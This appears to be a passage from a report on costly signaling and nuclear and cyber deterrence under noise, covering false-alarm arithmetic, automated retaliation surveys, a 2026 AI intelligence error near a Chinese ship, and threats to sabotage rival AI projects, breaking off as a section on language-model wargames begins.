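| 25% | 2 to 5 | 50% |
| 30% | None | 44% |

At an error rate of 10%, sending troops raises the chance of a withdrawal from 10% to 90%, so it is worth only 80% as much to either type as it would be without errors. Some costs that a resolved A would have accepted without errors, such as 9, are now too high. Reports of troops are also less convincing, because some are false and most senders are bluffing. Once the error rate passes 25%, B ignores the reports, so neither type has a reason to incur any cost.

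### When the sender chooses how much to spend

Many signals vary in strength. A can send one brigade or five, and B gets a rough estimate of how many A sent. Small errors in that estimate do surprising damage to the signaling.

Suppose B's estimate has a normally distributed error. B sets the best standard for its estimates, given that bluffers spend nothing, and a resolved A spends the best amount given that standard. The table shows the equilibrium of these two choices and whether a bluffer would then want to spend too.

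| Standard deviation of the error | Resolved A spends | Would a bluffer gain by spending? | Chance that B withdraws for a resolved A | Resolved A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | No | 100% | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | Yes | – | – |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | Yes, slightly | – | – |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | No | 92% | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 6.1 | No | 88% | 2.7 |
| 3.0 | 7.3 | No | 77% | 0.5 |

With an error of 0.1, separation fails because B's evidence is too good. If bluffers spend nothing, an estimate of 2 can only have come from a resolved A, so B should withdraw even though it expected 4. A then needs to spend only slightly more than 2, and B should withdraw at even lower estimates. The amount A must spend to look resolved keeps falling until bluffers are willing to spend it too. With no error, B never sees an amount between 0 and 4, so it has no reason to lower its standard. With larger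 errors, a resolved A has to spend well above the standard to be safe, which is more than a bluffer is willing to spend.

B could stop the slide by committing to a standard. If a program withdrew B's forces only when estimated spending exceeded 4, a resolved A would spend about 4.3 with an estimation error of 0.1, and a bluffer would spend nothing. But B would have to resist overriding the program after an estimate of 3, even though B could then be almost certain that A was resolved.

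### Which equilibria survive small errors

Mirman and Matthews (1983), in *Equilibrium Limit Pricing*, studied an established firm whose price gives a potential competitor clues about the industry. Demand changes at random after the firm acts, so the price is only statistical evidence. Signaling games without noise usually have many equilibria, and within each kind of equilibrium the size of the signal doesn't depend on what the receiver believed beforehand. Mirman and Matthews found that with noise the equilibrium can be unique and depends on those beliefs. In the example above, at an error of 1.5, a resolved A spends 5.2 if B initially thinks there is a 25% chance that A is resolved, and 5.9 if B thinks the chance is 10%.

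In *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997) studied which equilibria survive a small error in what the receiver sees, when the receiver has only two possible responses, such as withdrawing or staying. At least one equilibrium always survives, and often only one does. A surviving equilibrium is never fully revealing, because the receiver sometimes misreads the sender and responds wrongly.

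*Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2014) shows that even this partial separation disappears if the receiver can adjust its response by degrees. Suppose B withdraws further the more resolved it thinks A is, and expects a resolved A to spend 1 and a bluffer 0. With an error of 0.1, a resolved A that spends 0.9 looks almost as resolved as before and saves 0.1. The same argument applies to every positive amount, so when the error is small enough, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody spends anything. With a yes-or-no response, some separation can survive because A may lose the whole withdrawal if it spends slightly less near B's standard. Bilancini and Boncinelli warn that a public authority that pays to make signals clearer could therefore waste its money or even make matters worse.

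### What people do with noisy signals

People don't seem to follow this reasoning to its conclusion. In *Noisy signaling*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) used a standard game in which a high- or low-quality sender chooses how much to spend on a wasteful signal and a receiver then picks one of two responses. They added random noise to the signal and varied the amount of noise between treatments.

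In theory, if the receiver starts out skeptical, a separating equilibrium exists only at intermediate and high noise, where high-quality senders must spend more as noise increases. *Noisy signaling* (2009), the working-paper version, adds that an equilibrium in which both types send the same signal exists at every noise level.

In the laboratory, as noise increased, high-quality senders who tried to stand out spent more, and participants shifted from separating to behaving alike, even though theory allows both outcomes at those noise levels. At low noise, they separated although no separating equilibrium exists. De Haan and colleagues explain this behavior with a model in which people imitate others, form beliefs from experience and repeat what has worked. A program that searched for the cheapest signal that still worked might find the savings that people missed, much as a program could unravel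 cooperation in the electronic mail game.

Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, found a more favorable result for noise. They compared noisy and noise-free versions of a game under two starting beliefs. In their model, noise leaves a single equilibrium, in which the two types act differently. When the receiver started out optimistic about the sender, participants signaled significantly more with noise than without, as predicted. The results differ from de Haan and colleagues' mainly because Jeitschko and Normann's two types would prefer different actions even if nobody were watching, whereas both of de Haan and colleagues' types would rather spend nothing. Noise therefore does less harm to signals based on actions a resolved side would take anyway.

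### Four kinds of cost

The troops in the example are a sunk cost, since A pays for them whatever happens. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs from tying hands, in which leaders are penalized later, only if they fail to follow through. His example is a domestic audience that punishes a leader for breaking a public commitment.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these definitions combine two questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on following through. Treating the questions separately allows for two more kinds of cost. The last column of the table lists applications to AI from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

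| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of following through | Crisis example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Mobilizing troops | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public threat | A public commitment to test models |
| Installment | Later | None | Maintaining a base abroad | Continuing verification of AI systems |
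| Reducible | Now | Offsets the cost | Evacuating families from a base | Investment in more interpretable models |

Real signals often combine sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilization does both, because it is costly and also raises the chance of winning a war. In his model, bluffing can be part of an equilibrium, unlike in models with only one of the two mechanisms. Pure sunk-cost signals may be rare. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, found almost no clear-cut cases among the examples scholars commonly cite. States usually prefer to spend the money on improving their chances in a war or paying some of its costs in advance.

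The advantage of tied hands is that a sincere sender need not incur the penalty. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B will test A's threat. If A is bluffing, it gains 4 when B withdraws and incurs the penalty when B tests the threat, so a penalty of about 9.3 is enough to deter the bluff. If A is resolved, it never incurs the penalty. But if A's voters notice only half of all retreats, the penalty has to be twice as large. And if they sometimes mistake a sensible compromise for a retreat, a sincere government will sometimes incur it too.

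Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four kinds of cost to the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If an aggressive government expected to gain 100 from such AI, and a restrained one would gain only 10 from being trusted, no sunk cost could show rivals which one they faced, because the aggressive government would accept any cost the restrained one would, then wait for its chance. A penalty for breaking the promise could work in principle, but it would have to exceed 100, and Patell and Guest doubt that public disapproval would be that severe. They think restraint is easier to demonstrate if rivals are unsure whether the United States could gain such an advantage or would want to exploit it.

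Experimental evidence indicates that costly signals work on at least some decision makers. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both of Fearon's mechanisms affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve.

Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. Participants were told the exact cost, so the experiment shows how people respond when they have no uncertainty about it.

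### What fits into a decision window

Most costly signals are too slow to influence a commander who has six minutes to decide, because the sender must incur the cost, and the commander's side must see and understand it, within those six minutes.

| Kind of cost | Can the sender incur it in minutes? | Can the other side see and understand it in minutes? | Can the sender do it before a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
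| Sunk | Rarely, since large movements take days | Unlikely without advance notice | Yes, but it may say little about a later dispute |
| Tied hands | Yes, with a public statement | The words, yes, but the penalty is a guess | Yes, through treaties or standing promises |
| Installment | Only as a promise to pay | Only if the promise is believable | Yes, and years of payments are easy to check |
| Reducible | Partly, with orders to prepare | Only if intelligence picks them up quickly | Partly, for example by building shelters |

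In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had days to take in American signals. On October 22, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and said that families were leaving the US base at Guantanamo. Just before Khrushchev decided to write his October 26 letter proposing a settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that US hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek counts the evacuation and the hospital order as reducible costs, because both would have made a war less costly for the United States. Neither would have helped much as a signal if Khrushchev had had only six minutes to respond.

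More time also helps the receiver check what it saw. In the first example, B ignored a report of troops when its software was wrong 30% of the time. If B has time to take three independent readings and follow the majority, the error rate falls to about 22%. A report of troops then makes it 55% likely that the sender is resolved, which is enough for B to withdraw. A shorter window can therefore make a signal worthless even if the sender spends just as much on it.

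Sending signals before a crisis avoids time pressure, but governments and their aims change. Patell and Guest show that a signal that would be credible if the sender's intentions were fixed may not be credible if those intentions can change. Installment costs remain more credible than a single payment made years ago because the sender keeps paying. For example, Quek estimates that the United States spends about $260 million a year to keep nuclear weapons at one NATO base. Payments that a sender can stop at any time are less convincing and may need to be backed by a tied-hands commitment.

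The other side also has to understand what an act means. CSET warns that officials may misread AI-related signals if they lack the context to judge the technology, and recommends including such signals in exercises and talks with rivals. Automation also makes it less clear whether anyone intended the act. According to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, research suggests that security experts may be less forgiving of an accidental attack by an AI-directed system than of a human error, partly because they want to punish the rival for delegating lethal decisions.

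### Automated retaliation as a commitment

A leader who has made a public threat can still back down and accept the penalty. Automation can remove that choice, as it did on a small scale in Brown and MacKay's pricing example. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might balk at retaliating because the other side could destroy the country in return. A machine that launches under set conditions would do so regardless of that risk, so the threat may be easier to believe. The machine also doesn't need a leader to have time to decide during the crisis, provided the leader switches it on in advance and the other side knows it is on.

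The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain that, once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) stress that Dead Hand was defensive, but that a state could use automation to back up an act of aggression.

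They tested this in three survey experiments. In each, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

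| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, 2023 | Up 12.3 points | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 UK adults, 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 UK members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

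The second study used milder wording, leaving out a sentence that said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The members of Parliament saw both versions in random order, while each member of the public saw only one. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the research, also reports that explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than ambiguous ones.

The results suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective, but they differ on how. The public found the automated threat more credible, while the politicians became more willing to give in without finding it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. They also conclude that a state's incentive to automate is limited because the politicians didn't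 find the automated threat more credible. Even among the public in the first study, 42% to 47% supported defying the threat, depending on the version.

All participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real adversary would have to find that out. Announcing an automated system is easy, and from outside, a working system looks much like one that is switched off or has a secret override. A bluffer has good reason to pretend the system is on, because switching it on could start a war the bluffer never meant to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an uncertain claim could raise credibility if the other side thinks it might be true, but their experiments didn't test that.

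### The threat that can't be withheld

The strongest objection to automated retaliation is that a machine that must retaliate whenever it detects an attack will also retaliate after a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. A fully automated system would have had no one to make that judgment.

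Suppose everyone knows that a defender would never use nuclear weapons over a border province. A machine that launches them in response to 95% of attacks, and by mistake in 1% of crises, would deter an attacker who gains 10 from taking the province and loses 50 in a nuclear strike. But if nuclear war would be more than 100 times as bad for the defender as losing the province, the defender would be better off without the machine.

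As in Myerson's subtraction, a threat deters only through the risk that a provocation adds, so mistakes also weaken the threat. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and by more than 13 points if it didn't. If the two answers are comparable, automation added nothing to the threat's deterrent value, yet participants became more willing to back down. They may have been reacting to the overall danger, since Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could push a target to give in. A target that did Myerson's subtraction would see that giving in offered little protection from a machine that might fire anyway.

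Dead Hand reduced the risk of an accidental launch by requiring both a detected explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership, and by leaving the launch to a person. The system in the survey needed only one warning, and the act it was meant to prevent could be as small as a few aircraft taking off.

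## Deterrence with false alarms and short warning

A person or program that controls a retaliatory force must decide how strong a warning has to be before acting on it. If the threshold is low, few attacks go unanswered, but a peaceful rival may be hit by mistake. Myerson argued that deterrence requires the rival to believe both that an attack will bring punishment and that holding back will not. False alarms weaken the rival's belief that it will be safe if it holds back.

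Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds both beliefs in Schelling's account, which combines threats with assurances. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, derive the same requirement formally, as a version of Myerson's subtraction.

### How a shorter window multiplies false alarms

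Suppose a commander's sensors feed a running score that tends to be higher during an attack than in peacetime, and each minute adds an independent piece of evidence. As with the scores in Rahman's scheme, the average gap between the two cases grows faster than the random variation, so the gap measured in standard deviations grows with the square root of time. If it is 2 after one minute, it is 4 after four minutes and 6 after nine.

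If the scores follow a normal distribution and the commander wants to miss only 1% of attacks, the alarm has to sound at 2.33 standard deviations below the average attack score. With a separation of s, the chance of a false alarm is then

1 − Φ(s − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column of the table shows the opposite policy, in which the commander accepts false alarms in only 0.1% of peaceful crises and misses more attacks.

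| Decision window | Separation | False alarms if 1% of attacks go unnoticed | Missed attacks if false alarms stay at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 4 minutes | 4 | 4.7% | 18% |
| 1 minute | 2 | 63% | 86% |

Cutting the window from nine minutes to four makes false alarms about 400 times as common. With one minute left, the commander can only choose whether to err by acting on a false alarm or by ignoring a real attack.

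The earlier attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 50 if the defender retaliates, so the threat deters it only if attacking raises the chance of retaliation by more than 20 percentage points. In a one-minute window, a defender that keeps false alarms at 0.1% raises that chance by only 14 points, which is too little to deter the attack. A defender that catches 99% of attacks raises it by 36 points, which is enough, but also retaliates in 63% of crises in which the rival has not attacked. The increase is largest, at 68 points, when the standard for retaliating is halfway between the two averages, but the defender still strikes by mistake in 16% of peaceful crises.

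These figures assume that each minute's errors are independent. But a miscalibrated sensor or an outdated map stays wrong throughout the crisis, and watching longer doesn't average the mistake away. If there is also a lasting error half the size of one minute's random noise, a nine-minute window gives false alarms in 16% of peaceful crises instead of 0.01%, and no amount of waiting brings the rate below 4.7%. Extra time helps most when the commander uses it to consult a different source.

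### When real attacks are rare

A commander who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, which depends on how common attacks are. If one crisis in 1,000 involves an attack, 100,000 crises would include 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them.

| Decision window | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 99 | 12 | 89% |
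| 4 minutes | 99 | about 4,700 | 2% |
| 1 minute | 99 | about 63,000 | 0.2% |

If only one crisis in 100,000 involved an attack, an alarm after nine minutes of watching would be real just 8% of the time.

As deterrence works better, attacks become rarer, so a defender who reasons well has more cause to dismiss an alarm as false. An attacker who understands this will expect its attack to go unpunished. The defender could avoid this problem by retaliating automatically after every alarm, but nearly all its retaliation would then hit a rival that had not attacked.

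### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Staying peaceful is not very safe when the defender has one minute to judge a warning. In the example above, waiting carries a 63% risk of losing 50, an expected loss of 31. Suppose striking first would destroy some of the defender's weapons and so reduce the harm from retaliation to 40. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 10 − (0.99 × 40), a loss of about 30, so the peaceful side does slightly better by starting a war. With a four-minute window, the expected loss from waiting would be only 2.4, and striking first would be worse than waiting.

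The defender can make the same calculation, and it now has a real reason to expect an attack. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He described an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

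How far the fear grows depends on how strongly each side reacts to it. Suppose each side initially has a 5% chance of attacking, whether from aggression or by mistake. If each percentage point of fear makes a side half a point more likely to attack, the chance settles at 5/(1 − 0.5), or 10%. If it adds 0.9 points, the chance settles at 50%. If it adds a full point or more, the chance keeps rising until an attack is certain.

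Without the initial 5% risk, there would be nothing to multiply. Schelling similarly argued that the fear has no fundamental basis if both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. A short warning window can create that basis, because false alarms raise the initial risk. It probably also makes each side react more strongly, since a leader who has no time to check a warning again must either act on fear or ignore it.

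### When more weapons make peace less stable

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010) compares a world in which both sides know the payoffs and can coordinate on peace with one in which they assess the situation slightly differently. A simplified one-shot version, in which the payoff from peace is 0 and both sides have the same weapons, shows why this difference matters.

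| | Moderate stocks | Large stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a rival that waits | −20 | −30 |
| Both strike | −40 | −100 |
| Waiting and being struck | −50 | −200 |
| Risk of attack at which striking becomes better | 67% | 23% |

If each side is confident that the other will wait, larger stocks make peace more secure because they raise the loss from an unprovoked strike from 20 to 30. But they also raise the extra loss from waiting while the other side strikes, from 10 with moderate stocks to 100 with large ones. Less fear is therefore enough to make a heavily armed side strike.

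Now suppose that each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs, and that it strikes if war looks attractive enough. A side on the borderline can't tell whether the other's estimate is a little higher or a little lower than its own, so it puts the risk of attack at about 50%. Peace survives these small differences only if waiting is still the better choice at that risk. In the table, waiting is better with moderate stocks but not with large ones. As Baliga and colleagues summarize the 2010 result, acquiring arms can strengthen the incentive to strike first faster than it strengthens deterrence.

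Better warning would make the large stocks less dangerous, but only if each side believes the other's warning is good. A rival whose system gives false alarms in 4.7% of crises is well below the 23% limit, while one with a rate of 63% is far above it.

### When the defender doesn't know who attacked

The missile examples have only one possible attacker. A cyberattack may come from any of several states or from criminals, and the defender may not notice it at all. In Baliga and colleagues' model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike, and the defender sees a noisy signal of what happened and who did it. The defender may therefore see an attack that didn't occur, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party.

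In 1998, while preparing for possible action against Iraq, the US Department of Defense found intruders in its computer networks and traced them to Abu Dhabi. It blamed Iraq at first and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Possible attackers also affect one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and the others less, so the others attack more too. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, which directed suspicion at a country already known for hacking. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender who concentrates only on its main rivals may encourage everyone else to attack, which then makes it easier for the main rivals to avoid blame.

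Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in this model, for two reasons. When false alarms are rarer, an attack raises the chance of an alarm by more, and the defender trusts each alarm more and is readier to act on it.

Better detection can have the opposite effect. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

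Iran then improves its sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. At the old attack rates, an attack that looks Saudi would now be only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. This makes it less certain that Israeli-looking attacks are Israeli, and Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, and Iran detects more attacks than before but retaliates for none of them.

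Even clearer identification of attackers can backfire. Suppose that North Korea is the only possible attacker, and that the United States detects traffic from North Korean servers after 75% of attacks and falsely detects it in 25% of periods without an attack. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25% of the time, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it detects the traffic.

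American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea is responsible, but its absence counts as evidence of North Korea's innocence and makes the United States less willing to retaliate. In the model's new equilibrium, North Korea attacks 33% of the time.

The extra information helps if the United States can commit to a policy in advance. Before the discovery, it had to retaliate for slightly more than two-thirds of suspicious incidents to prevent all attacks, and so made a mistaken strike in about 17% of quiet periods. With the code as evidence, it could prevent all attacks by retaliating for every incident that contained the code and a little over a third of the others, which would reduce mistaken strikes to about 8% of quiet periods. But because no one would attack under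 this policy, every strike would hit an innocent country. The United States would know this, much as the firms in Green and Porter's model know that nobody cheated when they start a price war.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a policy essay by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), AI could make attribution easier because it can process more evidence than human investigators can, but attribution gets harder if many attackers use similar tools or if a program imitates another attacker's style.

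### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds registered on Soviet satellites as American missile launches, a false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed. Because the error was systematic, the satellites eventually reported five missiles. Waiting for another satellite reading would only have added more false evidence.

The error was dangerous because there was little time to check it. An American missile needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, and the leadership would have had only part of that time to decide. Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real before ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack.

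Petrov used information that the satellites did not provide. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved many more than five missiles. Suppose the alarm alone had implied a 50% chance of attack. If only one in 100 real first strikes would start so small, while most malfunctions would look small, seeing only five missiles would lower that chance to about 1%. He also distrusted the system because it was still new. A program could have applied the same reasoning, but only if its designers had thought of it beforehand.

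It is harder to say how much Petrov's decision mattered. He couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. But they would have had less time than he did, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and they might have trusted the warning more simply because a trained officer had passed it on.

### The Chinese ship of 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a similar near miss. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

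*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

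The account relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators asked for investigations, but that the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened.

| | Soviet alarm, 1983 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Satellites mistook sunlight for missiles | A chatbot misidentified cargo |
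| Haste | Missile flight times set the deadline | Forces began to act before anyone had checked the source |
| Human checking | An officer doubted the alarm at the start | An analyst passed the error on, and officials caught it just before the boarding |

If CNN's account is right, noise and poor checking did more damage in 2026 than a short window did. Cargo ships move slowly, so someone could have compared the report with the original intelligence before any aircraft took off. Wartime pressure and the drive to adopt AI quickly may explain why nobody did, but an organization chooses that kind of haste and can change it more easily than a missile's flight time.

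The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers therefore trusted the report as they would work that a person had checked. A "no human hands" notice, like those on some satellite intelligence products, might have prompted an earlier check.

A boarding would also have weakened China's belief that restraint is safe. If the ship was carrying nothing forbidden, Chinese officials would have seen the United States use force against a vessel that had complied, and they would have had less reason to think that complying would protect a ship the next time.

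### What a human check adds

A human reviewer reduces false alarms only by disagreeing with the machine when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer examines every alarm in the four-minute example, where the false-alarm rate is 4.7%. If the reviewer approves nine in ten false alarms, the rate falls only to 4.2%. If the reviewer instead has separate evidence that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, and both sources must agree before anyone retaliates, the rate falls to about 0.2%, but missed attacks rise from 1% to 6%.

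Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, compares the ship incident with Petrov's decision. He thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias, in which people trust an automated system too much and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford, told him that bad analysts always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

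A high volume of targets makes careful checking even harder. Keating reports that the United States struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war with the help of the Maven system. One was an elementary school in Minab, probably hit because of outdated data. The strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. A single reviewer working around the clock would have had less than a minute and a half per target. Many people presumably shared the work, but even with more time, a reviewer who sees only the same outdated record is unlikely to find the error.

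Requiring several people to agree can also help. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose the alliance has four members, and each votes to retaliate after 90% of attacks and 20% of false warnings.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after an attack | Retaliation after a false warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
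| 1 | 99.99% | 59% | 41 points |
| 2 | 99.6% | 18% | 82 points |
| 3 | 95% | 2.7% | 92 points |
| 4 | 66% | 0.2% | 65 points |

The last column is Myerson's subtraction, which statisticians call Youden's J. Aambø used it to compare voting rules in simulations of a four-member alliance and found that majority rule was usually best and that letting one member decide was worst overall.

Aambø assumes that the members judge independently, but acknowledges that real allies share intelligence and influence one another. If all four read the same AI-written report and believe it, they will vote the same way. The alliance will then retaliate after 20% of false warnings under any of the four rules, and the unanimous vote will look far more reassuring than it should.

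### Does AI shorten warning or thicken the fog?

Faster planning by the other side can shorten a commander's warning, but faster staff work can recover some of that time. Suppose a commander has nine minutes and staff need five of them to process data and prepare options. If AI does that work almost instantly, the commander can watch for nine minutes instead of four, and false alarms fall from 4.7% to 0.01%. This benefit disappears if the commander instead acts five minutes sooner.

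Lonergan sees the same ambiguity in punishment. A fast or autonomous response is harder to block, but a rival may doubt that the other side can still call it off if the rival complies. She also expects deterrence to benefit from better predictions of an adversary's intentions, if the algorithms and data are reliable.

Edward Geist, whose work Lonergan discusses, thinks AI may improve deception more than it improves detection, acting as a "fog of war machine". This would ease some strategists' worry that AI will find hidden missiles and submarines so reliably that one side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike. A country that can't be sure of finding all its rival's weapons has good reason not to attack.

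If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each of ten launchers, and the chances are independent, it finds all ten 60% of the time. If decoys and false data lower the chance for each to 80%, it finds all ten only 11% of the time. Even one surviving launcher might be enough to deter the attacker.

But deception that hides launchers can also confuse warning systems. If it reduces the separation between attack and peace signals from 4 standard deviations to 2, false alarms rise from 4.7% to 63%. Uncertainty about where the weapons are is stabilizing because it makes a first strike less attractive, but uncertainty about whether an attack has begun is destabilizing because it makes waiting more dangerous. Geist's argument is strongest for forces that can survive an attack, since their commanders can wait for better evidence instead of acting on a confused warning.

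It also requires leaders to know that their information is unreliable. An attacker is cautious if its software reports an 11% chance of finding every launcher, but not if misleading data causes it to report 95%. The ship incident makes this a concern because officials were acting on a false account that looked like ordinary intelligence. A program that produced confident but wrong assessments would make leaders' information less reliable without making them more cautious.

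### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Some proposals would use deterrence to control AI itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that a country close to building superintelligent AI could tempt a rival to strike first. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from dangerous bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

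The threat has to do more than impose a cost. If a state expects to gain 100 from such a project, and repairing the damage from sabotage would cost it only 20, no risk of paying the 20 will put it off. The sabotage has to take away the gain as well. Let R be the chance that sabotage stops a project that crosses the agreed line, and F the chance of the same sabotage against one that stays within it. The state is better off staying within the line if

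(1 − R) × 100 ≤ (R − F) × 20.

Even with no false alarms, sabotage would have to succeed at least 83% of the time to deter. At a 90% success rate, deterrence fails once the false-alarm rate F exceeds 40%. If the expected gain were 500 instead of 100, the minimum success rate would rise to 96%.

Building data centers and training large models takes months, so intelligence agencies have far longer to study a project than a commander has to study a missile warning. This seems at first to favor the defender. Lonergan suggests that credible threats to power supplies, data centers and access to chips might influence a rival's decision.

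Lonergan is more doubtful that states can deter development itself. They would have to describe a capability that doesn't exist yet and agree on signs that a project was close to reaching it. Development is also gradual, with no obvious moment when a project crosses the line. The same chips and electricity can support a commercial service or a military program, so months of additional satellite images might improve the evidence very little. This is the lasting error from the first example, which waiting doesn't remove. She thinks deterring particular military uses of AI may be more feasible.

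Attribution would be a problem for both sides. A state whose data center failed might not know whether the cause was a rival, a third country or a faulty cooling system. If it had agreed to stay within the limit and believed that a rival had sabotaged it anyway, it would have reason to retaliate, hide its next project or hurry to finish it. Private companies also complicate this, because they build much of the technology and may not share their governments' interest in complying.

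## Language models and automated forces in simulated crises

In the false-alarm calculations, each commander had fixed error rates and a fixed rule for acting on a warning. Players in a wargame have to interpret a rival's moves themselves. Researchers have now run such games with language models making the decisions, as well as with people.

### A nuclear crisis between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

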